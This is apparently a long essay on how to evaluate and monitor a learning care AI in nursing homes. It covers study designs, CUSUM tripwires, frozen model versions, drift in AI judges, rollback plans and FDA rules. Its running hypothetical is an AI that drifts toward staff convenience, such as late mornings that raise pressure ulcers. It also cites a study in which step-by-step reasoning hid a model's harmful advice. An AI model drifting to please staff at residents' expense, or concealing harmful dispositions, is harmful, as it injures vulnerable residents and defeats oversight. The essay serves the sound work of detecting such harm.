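Suppose the chain that runs Ruth's home has 100 homes and installs a care AI that learns from staff feedback in 50 of them. Over the next year, the share of residents with a pressure ulcer in those 50 rises from 8% to 11%. (These figures are invented.) The AI may have caused the rise by suggesting later mornings. But the homes may also have admitted frailer people or lost carers, a new owner may have cut their budgets, or CMS may have changed what counts as an ulcer. An evaluator who can't separate these causes might blame the AI for a rise it didn't cause, or let the vendor explain away a real harm.

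### How far staffing and a new definition can move the figures

In *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care*, Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2023) tested whether homes with more days of unusually low staffing scored worse on 12 quality measures, after allowing for average staffing. They used payroll records from 14,717 US homes between 2017 and 2019 to count the days on which a home's staffing fell at least 20% below its own average. Such days made up 5% of the total for nurse aides, who do most of the hands-on care, and 16% for licensed practical nurses, who rank between aides and registered nurses.

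Homes with steadier staffing mostly did better, but not by much. If two homes differed by one standard deviation (a typical gap between a home and the average) in how often they run short of practical nurses, the one that runs short less often would have a pressure ulcer rate 2.8% lower, or about 0.2 percentage points. An extra half-hour of aide time per resident per day went with a similar difference.

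These effects look tiny beside a three-point rise, but they don't rule out staffing as the cause. The study measured ordinary differences between homes, not what happens when a home loses a third of its carers in a month. It could also adjust for residents' illness only with home-wide averages, and one result suggests this wasn't enough. Homes with more practical-nurse hours had more ulcers, perhaps because homes with sicker residents employ more of these nurses.

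CMS redefined its ulcer measure for long-stay residents in the last quarter of 2018. The average was 5.5% under the old definition and 7.3% under the new one, a difference about nine times as large as the one associated with unsteady staffing. An evaluator who relied on published rates could have blamed a new AI for the change, as with the antipsychotic measure in 2026. She can avoid this by applying one definition to all the underlying assessments.

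### Risk adjustment and what it can hide

Analysts usually account for sicker residents with risk adjustment, which compares the number of bad outcomes at a home with the number expected from its residents' condition. They calculate the expected number by estimating each resident's risk from data on many homes, using facts such as age, diagnoses and how much help the person needs, and then adding up the risks.

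Suppose that in any three months, a resident who needs help to move in bed has a 6% chance of developing an ulcer, and anyone else has a 2% chance. If 1,000 of the 3,000 residents in the 50 homes need this help, the expected number of new ulcers is:

1,000 × 0.06 + 2,000 × 0.02 = 100

If 2,000 of them need it a year later, the expected number is:

2,000 × 0.06 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 140

If 150 residents then develop ulcers, the homes have 7% more than expected (150 ÷ 140 = 1.07). Without the adjustment, an evaluator who counted 100 the year before would report a 50% rise.

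Risk adjustment accounts only for recorded risks, and nursing home staff do most of the recording. Suppose the AI also drafts their notes and prompts them to record more often when residents get help moving in bed. The expected number of bad outcomes then rises even though residents are no frailer, so the homes seem to be doing better than they are.

A worse problem arises when the AI makes residents frailer. Suppose the extra 1,000 residents lost the strength to turn over because the AI kept suggesting late mornings. The expected number still rises from 100 to 140, so the adjustment hides 40 ulcers that the AI helped to cause. To avoid this, an evaluator should adjust for each resident's condition before the AI arrived, or on admission for those who moved in later. These assessments go out of date as residents age, which is one reason to have comparison homes, where residents are ageing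 too.

### Before and after, with and without

The simplest design compares the same homes before and after they install the AI, as Signature HealthCARE and the Dorset pilot did with their falls figures. In the invented chain, this comparison would attribute all three points of the rise to the AI. The design can also make the AI look better than it is, because managers often buy a new system after a bad few months, and a home that has had an unusually bad quarter will usually have a better one next, with or without a new system.

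Difference-in-differences makes use of the chain's other 50 homes. Suppose ulcers there rose from 8% to 9% over the same year. Then:

estimated effect of the AI = (11 − 8) − (9 − 8) = 2 percentage points

A harsh winter or a new owner of the whole chain would affect both the sites with the AI and those without it, so subtracting one group's change in ulcers from the other's should remove most of that effect. The groups don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that, without the AI, ulcers would have risen by the same amount in both. Nobody can observe that, but an evaluator can check whether the two groups moved in parallel over the two years before the AI arrived. She can also repeat the calculation as if the AI had arrived a year earlier. If she finds an apparent effect before there was any AI, something else is making the groups differ.

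The subtraction doesn't remove causes that affect only the AI homes. If the chain chose its most short-staffed homes for the AI, or installed a better documentation tool there in the same month, the two points include the effects of those differences.

Even a change that affects every home may not cancel out. Suppose ulcers stand at 9% in the AI homes and 6% in the others when CMS widens its definition, and the new definition raises every home's rate by a third, to 12% and 8%. The AI homes appear to have worsened by three points and the others by two, so subtracting one from the other gives one point of harm that doesn't exist. Comparing percentage changes instead of percentage points would avoid this error, but would create one if the new definition added the same number of points everywhere.

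### When private equity firms bought nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, largely with borrowed money, and typically aim to sell them within three to seven years. Research on the nursing homes they have bought is a good test of these methods because a purchase, like the introduction of an AI, happens on a known date and may coincide with a change in the mix of residents.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 US homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals, and compared them with other for-profit homes. The data covered 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays. The main outcome was death during the stay or within 90 days of leaving. About one patient in six died in that period, and a home can't conceal a death by leaving it off a form.

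Deaths rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, after a purchase, according to a difference-in-differences estimate adjusted for age, 17 groups of diseases and other facts about each patient. But the homes also began admitting people who were less likely to have dementia or depression and who needed less help with daily tasks. If these patients were also healthier in ways that nobody had recorded, the adjustment would have missed it, and the purchases would have looked safer than they were.

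The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that affects which home a patient enters but should not otherwise affect whether she dies. They chose distance, because families tend to pick a home nearby (half of the patients lived within 4.8 miles of theirs). For each patient, they subtracted the distance to the nearest other home from the distance to the nearest home owned by private equity. In the half of patients for whom a private equity home was relatively closer, 24% entered one, compared with 4% in the other half. The two halves were otherwise almost identical in age, sex and recorded illness, so where a patient lived worked somewhat like random assignment.

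A simplified calculation with an invented death rate gives the idea. Suppose deaths are 0.4 percentage points higher in the closer half. Only 20 in every 100 of those patients entered a private equity home because of where they lived, so those 20 must account for the whole difference:

0.4 ÷ (0.24 − 0.04) = 2 percentage points

The full method has many more controls, but it also gave an increase in the death rate of about two percentage points, or 11% of the average. That is more than five times the estimate from ordinary risk adjustment.

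Using the instrument lowered the estimate for pressure ulcers, from a rise of 8.5% with ordinary difference-in-differences to no rise. For worsening pain, the estimate was 10.5% without the instrument and 8.3% with it. An evaluator using only the ordinary method would have greatly underestimated the deaths and might have reported an ulcer problem that the purchases did not cause.

Gupta and colleagues could not prove that distance affects survival only through the choice of home. Their estimate also applies most directly to patients who choose a home because it is close, although a further analysis suggested a similar average effect for other patients. The firms had also chosen which homes to buy, so buying other homes might have had a different effect.

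*Private equity ownership and nursing home quality* (Huang and Bowblis, 2018) had earlier used the same kind of instrument in Ohio and found no such harm. The study followed long-stay residents of 691 for-profit homes from 2005 to 2010, and 98 of the homes belonged to chains involved in private equity deals. In the strictest analysis, the estimates for 15 of 17 quality measures favored private equity. Five of these differences were statistically significant, including less pain and fewer ulcers among low-risk residents.

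Both studies may be right, since they covered different residents, places and outcomes. Private equity could be worse for someone recovering from surgery than for someone who lives in the home. But the Ohio study did not measure deaths, and all 17 of its measures came from the MDS, so homes that merely recorded fewer problems would have looked better. The researchers also adjusted for how dependent residents were at each assessment, which could have hidden any harm caused by making them more dependent. A later study in JAMA Health Forum, summarised in RevCycleIntelligence's *Private Equity Nursing Homes Linked to Lower Quality, Higher Costs*, linked private equity ownership to more emergency visits and hospitalisations.

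Evaluators of a care AI should check whether the mix of residents changed when it arrived. Distance would be a poor instrument unless families could choose between nearby homes with and without the AI, but other chance geographic differences can be used instead.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The closest thing to a large-scale study of care technology and independent indicators comes from Japan. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 about their robots, staffing and quality of care. The robots included lifting aids, devices that help residents walk, and monitoring systems that tell staff when a resident has left her bed.

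Homes with more robots used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers, especially when the robots were for monitoring, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Homes with more robots that help residents to move had more falls, but these are hard to judge without knowing how much more the residents walked. The other results are the opposite of what convenience drift would produce, and are a reminder that technology that saves staff effort can leave residents better off. However, doubling the number of monitoring robots was also associated with 3% more care staff, so residents may have had fewer pressure ulcers because there were more people to turn them.

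But the homes chose whether to buy robots, and a well-run home might both invest in technology and take good care of its residents' skin. The researchers adjusted for management practices and other differences, but differences they didn't measure could still explain the result.

Three of the same researchers and a new co-author addressed that problem in a companion study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, August 2026). The study used 2017 data on 857 homes, 26% of which had a robot. The homes with robots were larger and more likely to have a human resources manager, which supports the worry about well-run homes. As an instrument, the study used the number of robots that each prefecture (Japan's equivalent of a county or state) planned to subsidise per nursing home. Homes in more generous prefectures were more likely to have robots, however well their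 managers ran them.

By this method, homes with robots employed 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, all of them on flexible and often part-time contracts. These homes also had less trouble keeping staff. The survey didn't record working hours, so residents may not have received more care. The instrument is also imperfect, because the fund that paid for the subsidies could pay for other improvements to care. The researchers allowed for this by noting which prefectures also subsidised recruitment or better facilities.

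The 2026 study has the stronger design, but it did not measure ulcers, restraints or falls. The other study did look at how residents fared, with results that Eggleston and colleagues themselves call correlational. The title of the account by Stanford's own Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, therefore goes further than the evidence. An obvious next step would be to combine the two approaches by using subsidies as an instrument to estimate robots' effect on ulcers and restraints.

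### Letting chance decide which homes go first

A chain that is about to install an AI will probably need months to reach all its homes, so it could draw lots for the order. It then wouldn't need an instrumental variable, which researchers look for when they can't assign the treatment themselves. Statisticians call this design a stepped-wedge trial. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* (Haines, Botti and colleagues, 2021) describes how every site starts without the new practice and adopts it at a randomly chosen step. Each home therefore provides data both with and without the AI. Because homes switch in different months, an evaluator can also separate the AI's effect from the effect of a winter outbreak that hits every home.

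Managers tend to like this design because every home eventually gets the system. That is also its main disadvantage for detecting drift, because the AI may not drift until after the chain has installed it everywhere, when no homes without it are left for comparison.

Harm that builds slowly can be missed if the comparison homes already have the AI. Suppose ulcers rise by half a percentage point every quarter in homes with the AI, and one group of homes gets it in January and another in July. Between July and September, ulcers rise by half a point in both groups, so an evaluator who uses the January homes as the comparison will conclude that the AI did nothing in the July homes. Gupta and colleagues faced the same risk because private equity firms bought homes in different years, and one of their checks used only homes that private equity had never owned as the comparison. A chain should likewise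 keep a few randomly chosen homes without the AI until the end.

If every home already uses the AI, the evaluator can switch it off at random instead. For an indicator that responds within days, such as time in bed, she could switch it off in each home for randomly chosen weeks. If residents spend 20 minutes longer in bed in the weeks with the AI, the AI is probably the cause. Repeating this each quarter could also reveal drift, because the gap would grow from 20 minutes to, say, 60.

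Turning the AI on and off in random weeks wouldn't work for measuring ulcers or weight, since harm from a week with the AI could appear in a week without it. It may also understate the effect on time in bed, because carers used to late mornings could keep to them when the suggestions stop.

### Taking movement alarms away from hospital wards

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, tested whether hospitals could safely withdraw alarms that staff relied on to warn them when a patient tried to get up. They recruited 18 Melbourne wards that used the alarms, paired them, and drew lots for the month in which each pair would change. One ward in each pair then had to cut its use of alarms to below 3% of patients, and the other had to stop using them altogether. The trial ran for ten months and covered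 157,037 patient days.

The researchers set out to show that removing alarms would not increase falls much, which is easier than proving it makes no difference. A committee of managers and clinicians from the hospitals decided in advance that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient days, on wards that had been recording about ten.

On wards that cut back on alarms, the best estimate was an increase of 0.2 falls per 1,000 patient days, and the largest plausible increase was 2.00, just inside the limit. On wards that stopped using alarms, the best estimate was an increase of 0.9, but the largest plausible increase was 3.68, so an increase above the limit could not be ruled out. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

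The trial found no clear change in the rate of new pressure injuries. The best estimate for wards that stopped using alarms was a fall of 0.4 per 1,000 patient days, from an average of about 1.7, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.5. So the trial doesn't show whether alarms keep people in bed long enough to damage their skin, although that question was part of the reason for measuring pressure injuries.

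The random order makes it unlikely that some unrelated difference between wards produced the results. A bigger problem is that many wards did not follow their assignments. Wards assigned to cut back were within the target range in only 22 of 45 monthly readings, and wards assigned to stop had no alarms in 29 of 45. Staff could still use an alarm when they judged that safety required it. Departures from the assignments make the groups more alike, which shrinks any real difference between them and makes it easier for a trial like this to find removal acceptable. The narrow pass for cutting back is therefore less reassuring. Hospital patients also usually leave within days, so the result may not hold for someone who lives with an alarm for years.

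Even so, the trial shows that an evaluator can randomise the removal of a safety device while checking every month for harm. Haines and colleagues explain that they tested two versions of removal because of a warning from hospital staff in an earlier project on weekend physiotherapy and similar services. The staff had warned that if the trial compared only the existing service with none, clinicians elsewhere would dismiss the result by saying that their own service was better. An AI vendor could likewise dismiss a result by saying that its latest update is better than the version tested.

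### When every home shares one learning model

Unlike with alarms or new owners, feedback from one home can change what a learning system suggests in others. Suppose the vendor tunes a single model on feedback from all its customers. When carers in one home accept late mornings for residents, the suggestions change in every other home, including those whose carers would have got everyone up at eight. If ulcers rise from 8% to 11% in every home with the AI, comparing these homes with each other will show no difference, however far the model has drifted.

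Comparison with homes that don't use the AI would still reveal the harm, but few such homes may be left once most chains have bought such a system. The comparison also can't show whether the AI learned to favour staff convenience after it arrived or did so from the first day, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest it might. Going back to an earlier version would help only if the AI learned this after it arrived.

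The way to separate the two is to keep a frozen version, a copy of the AI that stops learning, at some randomly chosen homes while the others receive updates as usual. With invented figures, the result after a year might look like this:

| Homes | Residents with an ulcer before | After a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning version | 8% | 11% | +3 points |
| Frozen version | 8% | 9.5% | +1.5 points |
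| No AI | 8% | 9% | +1 point |

The AI as first installed would account for half a point of the rise (1.5 − 1), and its later updates for another one and a half points (3 − 1.5). These add up to the two points that difference-in-differences found earlier. Without the frozen homes, an evaluator would know the total but not that most of it came from the updates.

Nobody seems to have published such a trial with a care AI, so the practical details have to come from reasoning and from trials like the one in Melbourne. The chain should randomly assign whole homes to each version, rather than individual residents, because a carer who gets used to one version's late mornings with Ruth will probably treat the woman in the next room the same way. Someone other than the vendor should make the random assignment, or the frozen version may end up in the homes with the most problems.

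The freeze has to cover the model, the vendor's standing instructions to it, and the alert thresholds, because the instructions and thresholds can also drift toward convenience if staff complain often enough. If the product runs on a chat model hosted by another company, that company may update or retire the model without asking the chain, so the vendor needs a contract that keeps the old version available. Urgent safety fixes should go to both groups of homes, and the date should be recorded.

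One advantage over the alarm trial is that staff needn't know which version they have. They can see whether a bed has an alarm, but two versions of the same software can look identical on a carer's tablet. The nurses who examine residents' skin needn't know either, which prevents their expectations from affecting what they record.

A frozen version also becomes outdated. It won't know about a drug that doctors began prescribing last month, and it misses any real improvements in the updates. If residents in the frozen homes suffer as a result, the gap between the groups narrows and understates the drift. To address this, the chain could freeze a new copy every year and draw lots again, testing each year's learning separately. But it should keep at least one old copy running in a few homes, because a drift of half a point a year might be too small to detect in any annual comparison and still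 add up to two points after four years.

An evaluator should also compare the two versions on short-staffed mornings alone, in case the AI has learned to recommend lie-ins only to hurried teams. Residents will probably get up later on those mornings in both groups of homes, but they should not get up much later with the learning version than with the frozen one.

If the vendor tunes a separate copy of the AI for each home, comparisons between homes become useful again. Copies that learn from the most overstretched staff should drift furthest, and an evaluator could check whether they do. It would still be worth keeping some homes on a frozen copy, because overstretched staff can harm residents even if the AI hasn't drifted.

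The three-group design from Melbourne would suit a chain that already uses the AI in every home. All the homes would start with the learning version. In a randomly chosen month, one home in each pair would switch to the frozen version and the other would stop using the AI. The vendor could make the switch remotely, so the homes should keep to their assigned version better than the wards did. But the evaluator would depend on the vendor to keep the frozen version unchanged. She can check this by sending the same fifty invented cases to every home's system each month. The frozen version's answers may vary a little between runs, but if they shift steadily toward later mornings, someone has changed it.

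## When should a tripwire sound, and what should happen then?

If a tripwire's threshold is too low, the alarm will sound so often that managers learn to ignore it. If it is too high, residents will develop ulcers while the evaluator waits for proof. The range of workable thresholds depends on how many residents she is watching.

### Why one home is too small

Suppose 8% of the 60 residents in Ruth's home normally have a pressure ulcer. The evaluator should expect 4.8 cases, but the count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

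√(60 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 2.1

If convenience drift raises the rate to 12%, the expected count becomes 7.2, only a little over one standard deviation above the count expected without drift. Even with no change in the rate, the home would have seven or more cases about one time in five. Setting the alarm at nine cases would cut false alarms to just under 5% of checks, but the alarm would catch the rise to 12% only 29% of the time.

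Twenty such homes, with 1,200 residents, would have 96 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 9.4. The same rise adds 48 cases, or about five standard deviations. If the 8% comes from a single earlier count, chance affects both counts and the gap shrinks to about 3.6 standard deviations. Residents of one home also tend to do badly together, for example during an outbreak, which reduces the margin further, but a rise of this size should still stand out.

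*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes the same problem in Bavarian hospitals. The smallest hospitals treated only about seven patients a year who counted toward a typical indicator. If a complication normally affects 1.25% of patients, 92% of groups of seven will have no cases, and 84% will still have none if the odds double. The paper suggests, among other things, combining several years of data, but a vendor may update a care AI many times in that period, so a chain should combine data from its homes instead.

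Combining data from all the homes can hide a serious problem in one of them, which matters if the vendor tunes a separate copy of the AI for each. If the ulcer rate in Ruth's home tripled to 24%, the total for the 20 homes would rise by only one standard deviation, but her home's own count would rise by more than four. It makes sense to watch the whole chain for small changes and each home for large ones.

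### The cost of watching six indicators

An evaluator who checks six indicators every quarter makes 24 checks a year. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

The checks are not independent, since a resident who stays in bed may also eat less and see fewer people. False alarms therefore cluster, so more years pass without any, but the average stays at 1.2 a year. A chain that ran all 24 checks in each of 50 homes would have about 60 false alarms a year.

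Allowing each check only a 0.2% chance of a false alarm would bring the yearly risk back to about 5%. But the alarm at Ruth's home would then sound only once 13 residents, more than one in five, had ulcers. A less strict rule is to act only when two of the six indicators cross their 5% limits in the same quarter. If the checks are independent, that would happen by chance in about one year in eight.

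Very large chains have the opposite problem, because a change too small to matter can set off the tripwire. With 20,000 residents, a rise from 8% to 8.6% would be three standard deviations, although few people would withdraw a useful system over it. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin the evaluator chose beforehand on clinical grounds, rather than whether it has changed at all. They also want separate checks on groups of patients, because an average can hide harm to a few. In a care home, one such group would be residents who can't turn over by themselves.

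### Control charts and CUSUM

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in manufacturing a century ago, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. The chart plots an outcome for each week or month against two limits, often three standard deviations above and below the average. When a point falls outside the limits, someone looks for a cause.

For rare events, plotting the time between them works better. *Reducing Serious Hospital-acquired Pressure Injuries in Pediatric Intensive Care Units* did this for the deepest pressure injuries in three children's units. A signal was either one point outside the limits or eight in a row on the same side of the centre line. A chain could chart the days between stage 3 or 4 ulcers in the same way.

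A simple control chart judges each month almost alone, so it is slow to notice a small rise that persists. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + W<sub>t</sub>)

Here C<sub>t</sub> is the total after month t, and W<sub>t</sub> is that month's score, which is positive in a bad month and negative in a good one. The total never drops below zero, so a long run of good months can't offset a later decline.

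Suppose outside nurses examine 100 randomly chosen residents across the 20 homes each month. They normally find eight with an ulcer, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 12. She can score each month as the number of cases minus ten, the midpoint, and set the alarm at eight:

| Month | Residents with an ulcer | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | +1 | 1 |
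| 3 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 11 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 13 | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | +2 | 8 (alarm) |

No single month here is alarming. With these settings, a false alarm would occur about once in 15 years, and the chart would take about four and a half months on average to detect a real rise to 12%. A rule that sounded only when one month reached 16 cases would give false alarms about as often but take seven months to detect the same rise. The total was last at zero in month 3, so the trouble may have begun around month 4, and the evaluator should look first at what changed then.

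To choose the limit, Hubig and colleagues simulate many runs in which nothing has changed, record the highest total in each, and set the limit so that only 5% of runs exceed it. They also adjust the scores for each patient's risk. For a care AI, this should again be the patient's risk before the AI was introduced.

In real data for 2017, 34 of 261 charts signalled, compared with about 13 expected by chance. But for two of the three indicators, the baseline was the Bavarian average, so an alarm could mean that a hospital had always been worse than average, not that it had declined.

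A lower limit detects harm sooner but produces more false alarms. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) applies CUSUM to counts of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth at a Bristol hospital. For first-time mothers, one limit gave a false alarm every 1,730 births on average and took 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds of poor condition. A limit 50% higher gave a false alarm every 4,420 births but took 1,300 births to detect the same rise.

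With the lower limit, the chart signalled twice in 2005, and Sibanda and Sibanda concluded that the rate had risen. They may be right, but the hospital had 1,966 such births that year, so one false alarm would not have been surprising.

### Looking at the data every day

The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test applies to a single look at the data. Bed sensors produce new data every night, and an evaluator who reruns the test every morning adds another chance of a false alarm each time.

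In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often repeated testing causes false alarms in software that monitors AI products. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated each time a new score arrived, gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, and in 67% of such runs on a second dataset.

Li's alternative works like a bet, and the ulcer example shows how. Suppose an evaluator starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the ulcer rate is still 8%. Each time a nurse examines a resident, the evaluator multiplies her money by 1.5 (0.12 ÷ 0.08) if there is an ulcer and by 0.957 (0.88 ÷ 0.92) if there isn't. If the rate really is 8%, the average multiplier is one:

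0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.957 = 1

She therefore can't expect to make a profit. Her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, however often she looks, according to a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939.

Hubig and colleagues' CUSUM uses the logarithms of these multipliers as its scores, but resets the total whenever it would fall below zero. A CUSUM will therefore sound eventually even if nothing changes, while the bet may never sound. But the bet is slow if trouble starts late. After a quiet year of 100 examinations a month, the evaluator would have lost almost all her money, and a rise to 12% would take about 14 more months to bring her to £20. She can start a new bet after each major update, but each new bet carries its own risk of a false alarm. CUSUM is the better choice for drift that could begin at any time.

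### Time in bed first, ulcers as confirmation

Time in bed should rise well before ulcers do, so it can serve as an early warning and ulcers as confirmation. Requiring both to rise before anyone acts would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more real cases and delay action until residents had developed ulcers. If each indicator has a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 80% of real cases, and their errors are independent, requiring both would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25% but catch only 64% of real cases.

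Each indicator should trigger a different response. If time in bed stays half an hour above its usual level for two weeks, the vendor stops updating the AI and the nurses examine 200 residents a month instead of 100. A false alarm would only delay updates and add 100 examinations a month, and the extra examinations roughly halve the time needed to tell whether ulcers have increased. If the ulcer CUSUM then sounds, the chain returns to an earlier version of the AI.

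Li tested a similar approach on AI-written answers, using an expensive check more often as evidence of a problem built up. This approach cost about a quarter as much as checking every answer but took longer to detect the problem.

A month without a rise in ulcers doesn't clear the AI, because it may be too early for one to show. Ulcers may also rise without any increase in time in bed, for example if residents sit in chairs longer. The ulcer CUSUM therefore has to keep running even when the first alarm hasn't sounded.

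### Has the AI changed, or the measurement?

An alarm can also sound because the people or software doing the measuring have changed. Li studied this problem in AI judges, which are models that grade another AI's output. A chain might use one to check the care notes that its AI drafts. If the judge's developer updates it without notice, the notes can seem to get worse when their quality hasn't changed.

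Li's solution is to have the judge regrade, at regular intervals, a few cases from a fixed set that people have already graded. The cases never change, so if their grades shift, the judge must have changed. When the main alarm and the alarm on the fixed cases sound close together, the method attributes both to a change in the judge.

In Li's tests, this method detected a real change of model version in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. But it needs enough fixed cases. With 50 instead of 200, regraded a quarter as often, it attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

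*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which changing only a judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed in AI-written notes from 9.3% to 79.0%. The paper also cites research in which judges did little better than chance at noticing that someone had removed a fact from a note. A judge like that could easily pass a note that left out the blister on Ruth's heel. Fixed cases can't show whether a judge still works on today's patients, so Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to review a sample of new cases as well.

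The same idea would work for the nurses who examine residents' skin. Every month, each nurse could grade ten photographs of ulcers whose stage a panel had already agreed on. If the nurses began to grade the same photographs more severely, a rise in recorded ulcers might come from the change in their grading. Photographs would be a poor test for stage 1, since they can't show whether redness fades when the skin is pressed.

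### A response fixed in advance

If a chain waits until the alarm to decide what to do, the vendor will probably blame the winter and managers will be reluctant to lose a system that saves time. It should therefore agree on the steps before it installs the AI. The deadlines here are only suggestions:

| Step | Deadline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stop updates | Same day, automatically | Keeps the AI from changing during the investigation |
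| Examine residents | Two days | Finds anyone who needs care now |
| Check the data | One week | Shows whether the rise is real |
| Return to an earlier version | As soon as the data check confirms the rise, or at once if the examinations find serious harm | Limits further harm |
| Replay fixed cases through the old and new versions | Two weeks | Shows whether the AI's advice has changed |

Sibanda and Sibanda put checking the data first, which makes sense when the alarm concerns only a statistic. In a care home, the examinations shouldn't wait for that check. If Ruth has a sore heel, she needs treatment whether or not the AI contributed to it.

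The evaluator checks the data for new definitions, changed sensor settings, missing residents and new documentation software. She should also check whether homes have started to report ulcers they used to leave out. If she finds such a cause, she corrects the figures and runs the CUSUM again.

Stopping updates doesn't undo what the AI has already learned, so the chain may also need to return to an earlier version, which in the example above would be from month 3 or before. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend rollback criteria that apply even if an AI judge's scores are improving. The criteria should also apply even if staff acceptance rates are rising, since drift toward staff convenience would raise them.

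Returning to an earlier version can bring back old faults. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe output may remove a safeguard, so someone should test the fallback before it is needed. For a care AI, the test should check that the old version works with current medication lists and still sends urgent alerts.

For the replay, the evaluator gives both versions the same cases about invented residents and compares their advice. She should include pairs of cases that differ only in how many carers are on shift, to check whether the new version has learned to suit hurried teams.

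AI models can answer the same question differently each time, so some differences between versions will be noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first has each version answer every question twice, to see how much its answers vary when nothing has changed. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change Kaplan could detect was about three percentage points in a model with steady answers and 6.5 to 11 points in less steady ones. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

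Kaplan also found that step-by-step reasoning can hide the change. A model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned before answering, but on 42% with reasoning switched off. Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so the evaluator should replay the cases with the setting used on the carers' tablets, and preferably with the other setting too. Kaplan trained small models on deliberately bad advice, so drift from staff feedback may look different.

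If both versions give the same advice, the updates probably didn't cause the problem. Comparing homes on a frozen version with homes that don't use the AI can then show whether the problem comes from the AI as first installed or from something else.

After the investigation, the CUSUM has to restart. Hubig and colleagues note that resetting it to zero is right only if someone has found and fixed the problem, which is hard to ensure. Otherwise, it can restart partway to the limit so that it sounds sooner if the problem persists.

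### Who should decide

The vendor loses money when a customer rejects its updates, and the manager of Ruth's home may lose the staff time that the AI saves, so neither should be able to overrule the alarm. A sensible arrangement is for updates to stop automatically, and for a senior nurse or doctor who isn't responsible for the chain's costs to decide whether to return to an earlier version. Restarting updates should need a second signature, from someone outside the company.

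Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, divide the work differently, with developers tracking whether the AI has drifted and the organisations that use it monitoring whether it is safe in practice. Most of the authors work for Google, which develops such systems. The division is practical because only the vendor can see every customer's version, but it makes the company with the most to lose from a finding of drift responsible for detecting it. They also say that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough, and that data held in separate organisations may limit monitoring. A chain that shares its ulcer counts with other customers of the same vendor would detect a problem sooner than one that monitors only its own.

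### What the rules require after installation

US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition is that the software doesn't process signals from sensors or similar equipment, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). An AI that works only from written care notes might therefore be exempt, while one that reads a bed sensor for a medical purpose might not. Exempt software doesn't have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

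If the software is a medical device, its maker can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future updates. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the maker must carry out the changes exactly as planned. An AI that learns from carers' taps would have to learn only within limits its maker had described in the plan.

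In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of output, and monitoring for declining performance. It also covers monitoring the general model the product is built on, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

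None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for monitoring after sale may need new legal powers. In September 2025, the FDA asked what should trigger a reassessment of an AI device, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

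Few makers seem to have gone further on their own. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some makers may have had plans they didn't publish. Dolin and colleagues' own proposals cover AI that predicts or diagnoses, but not generative AI.

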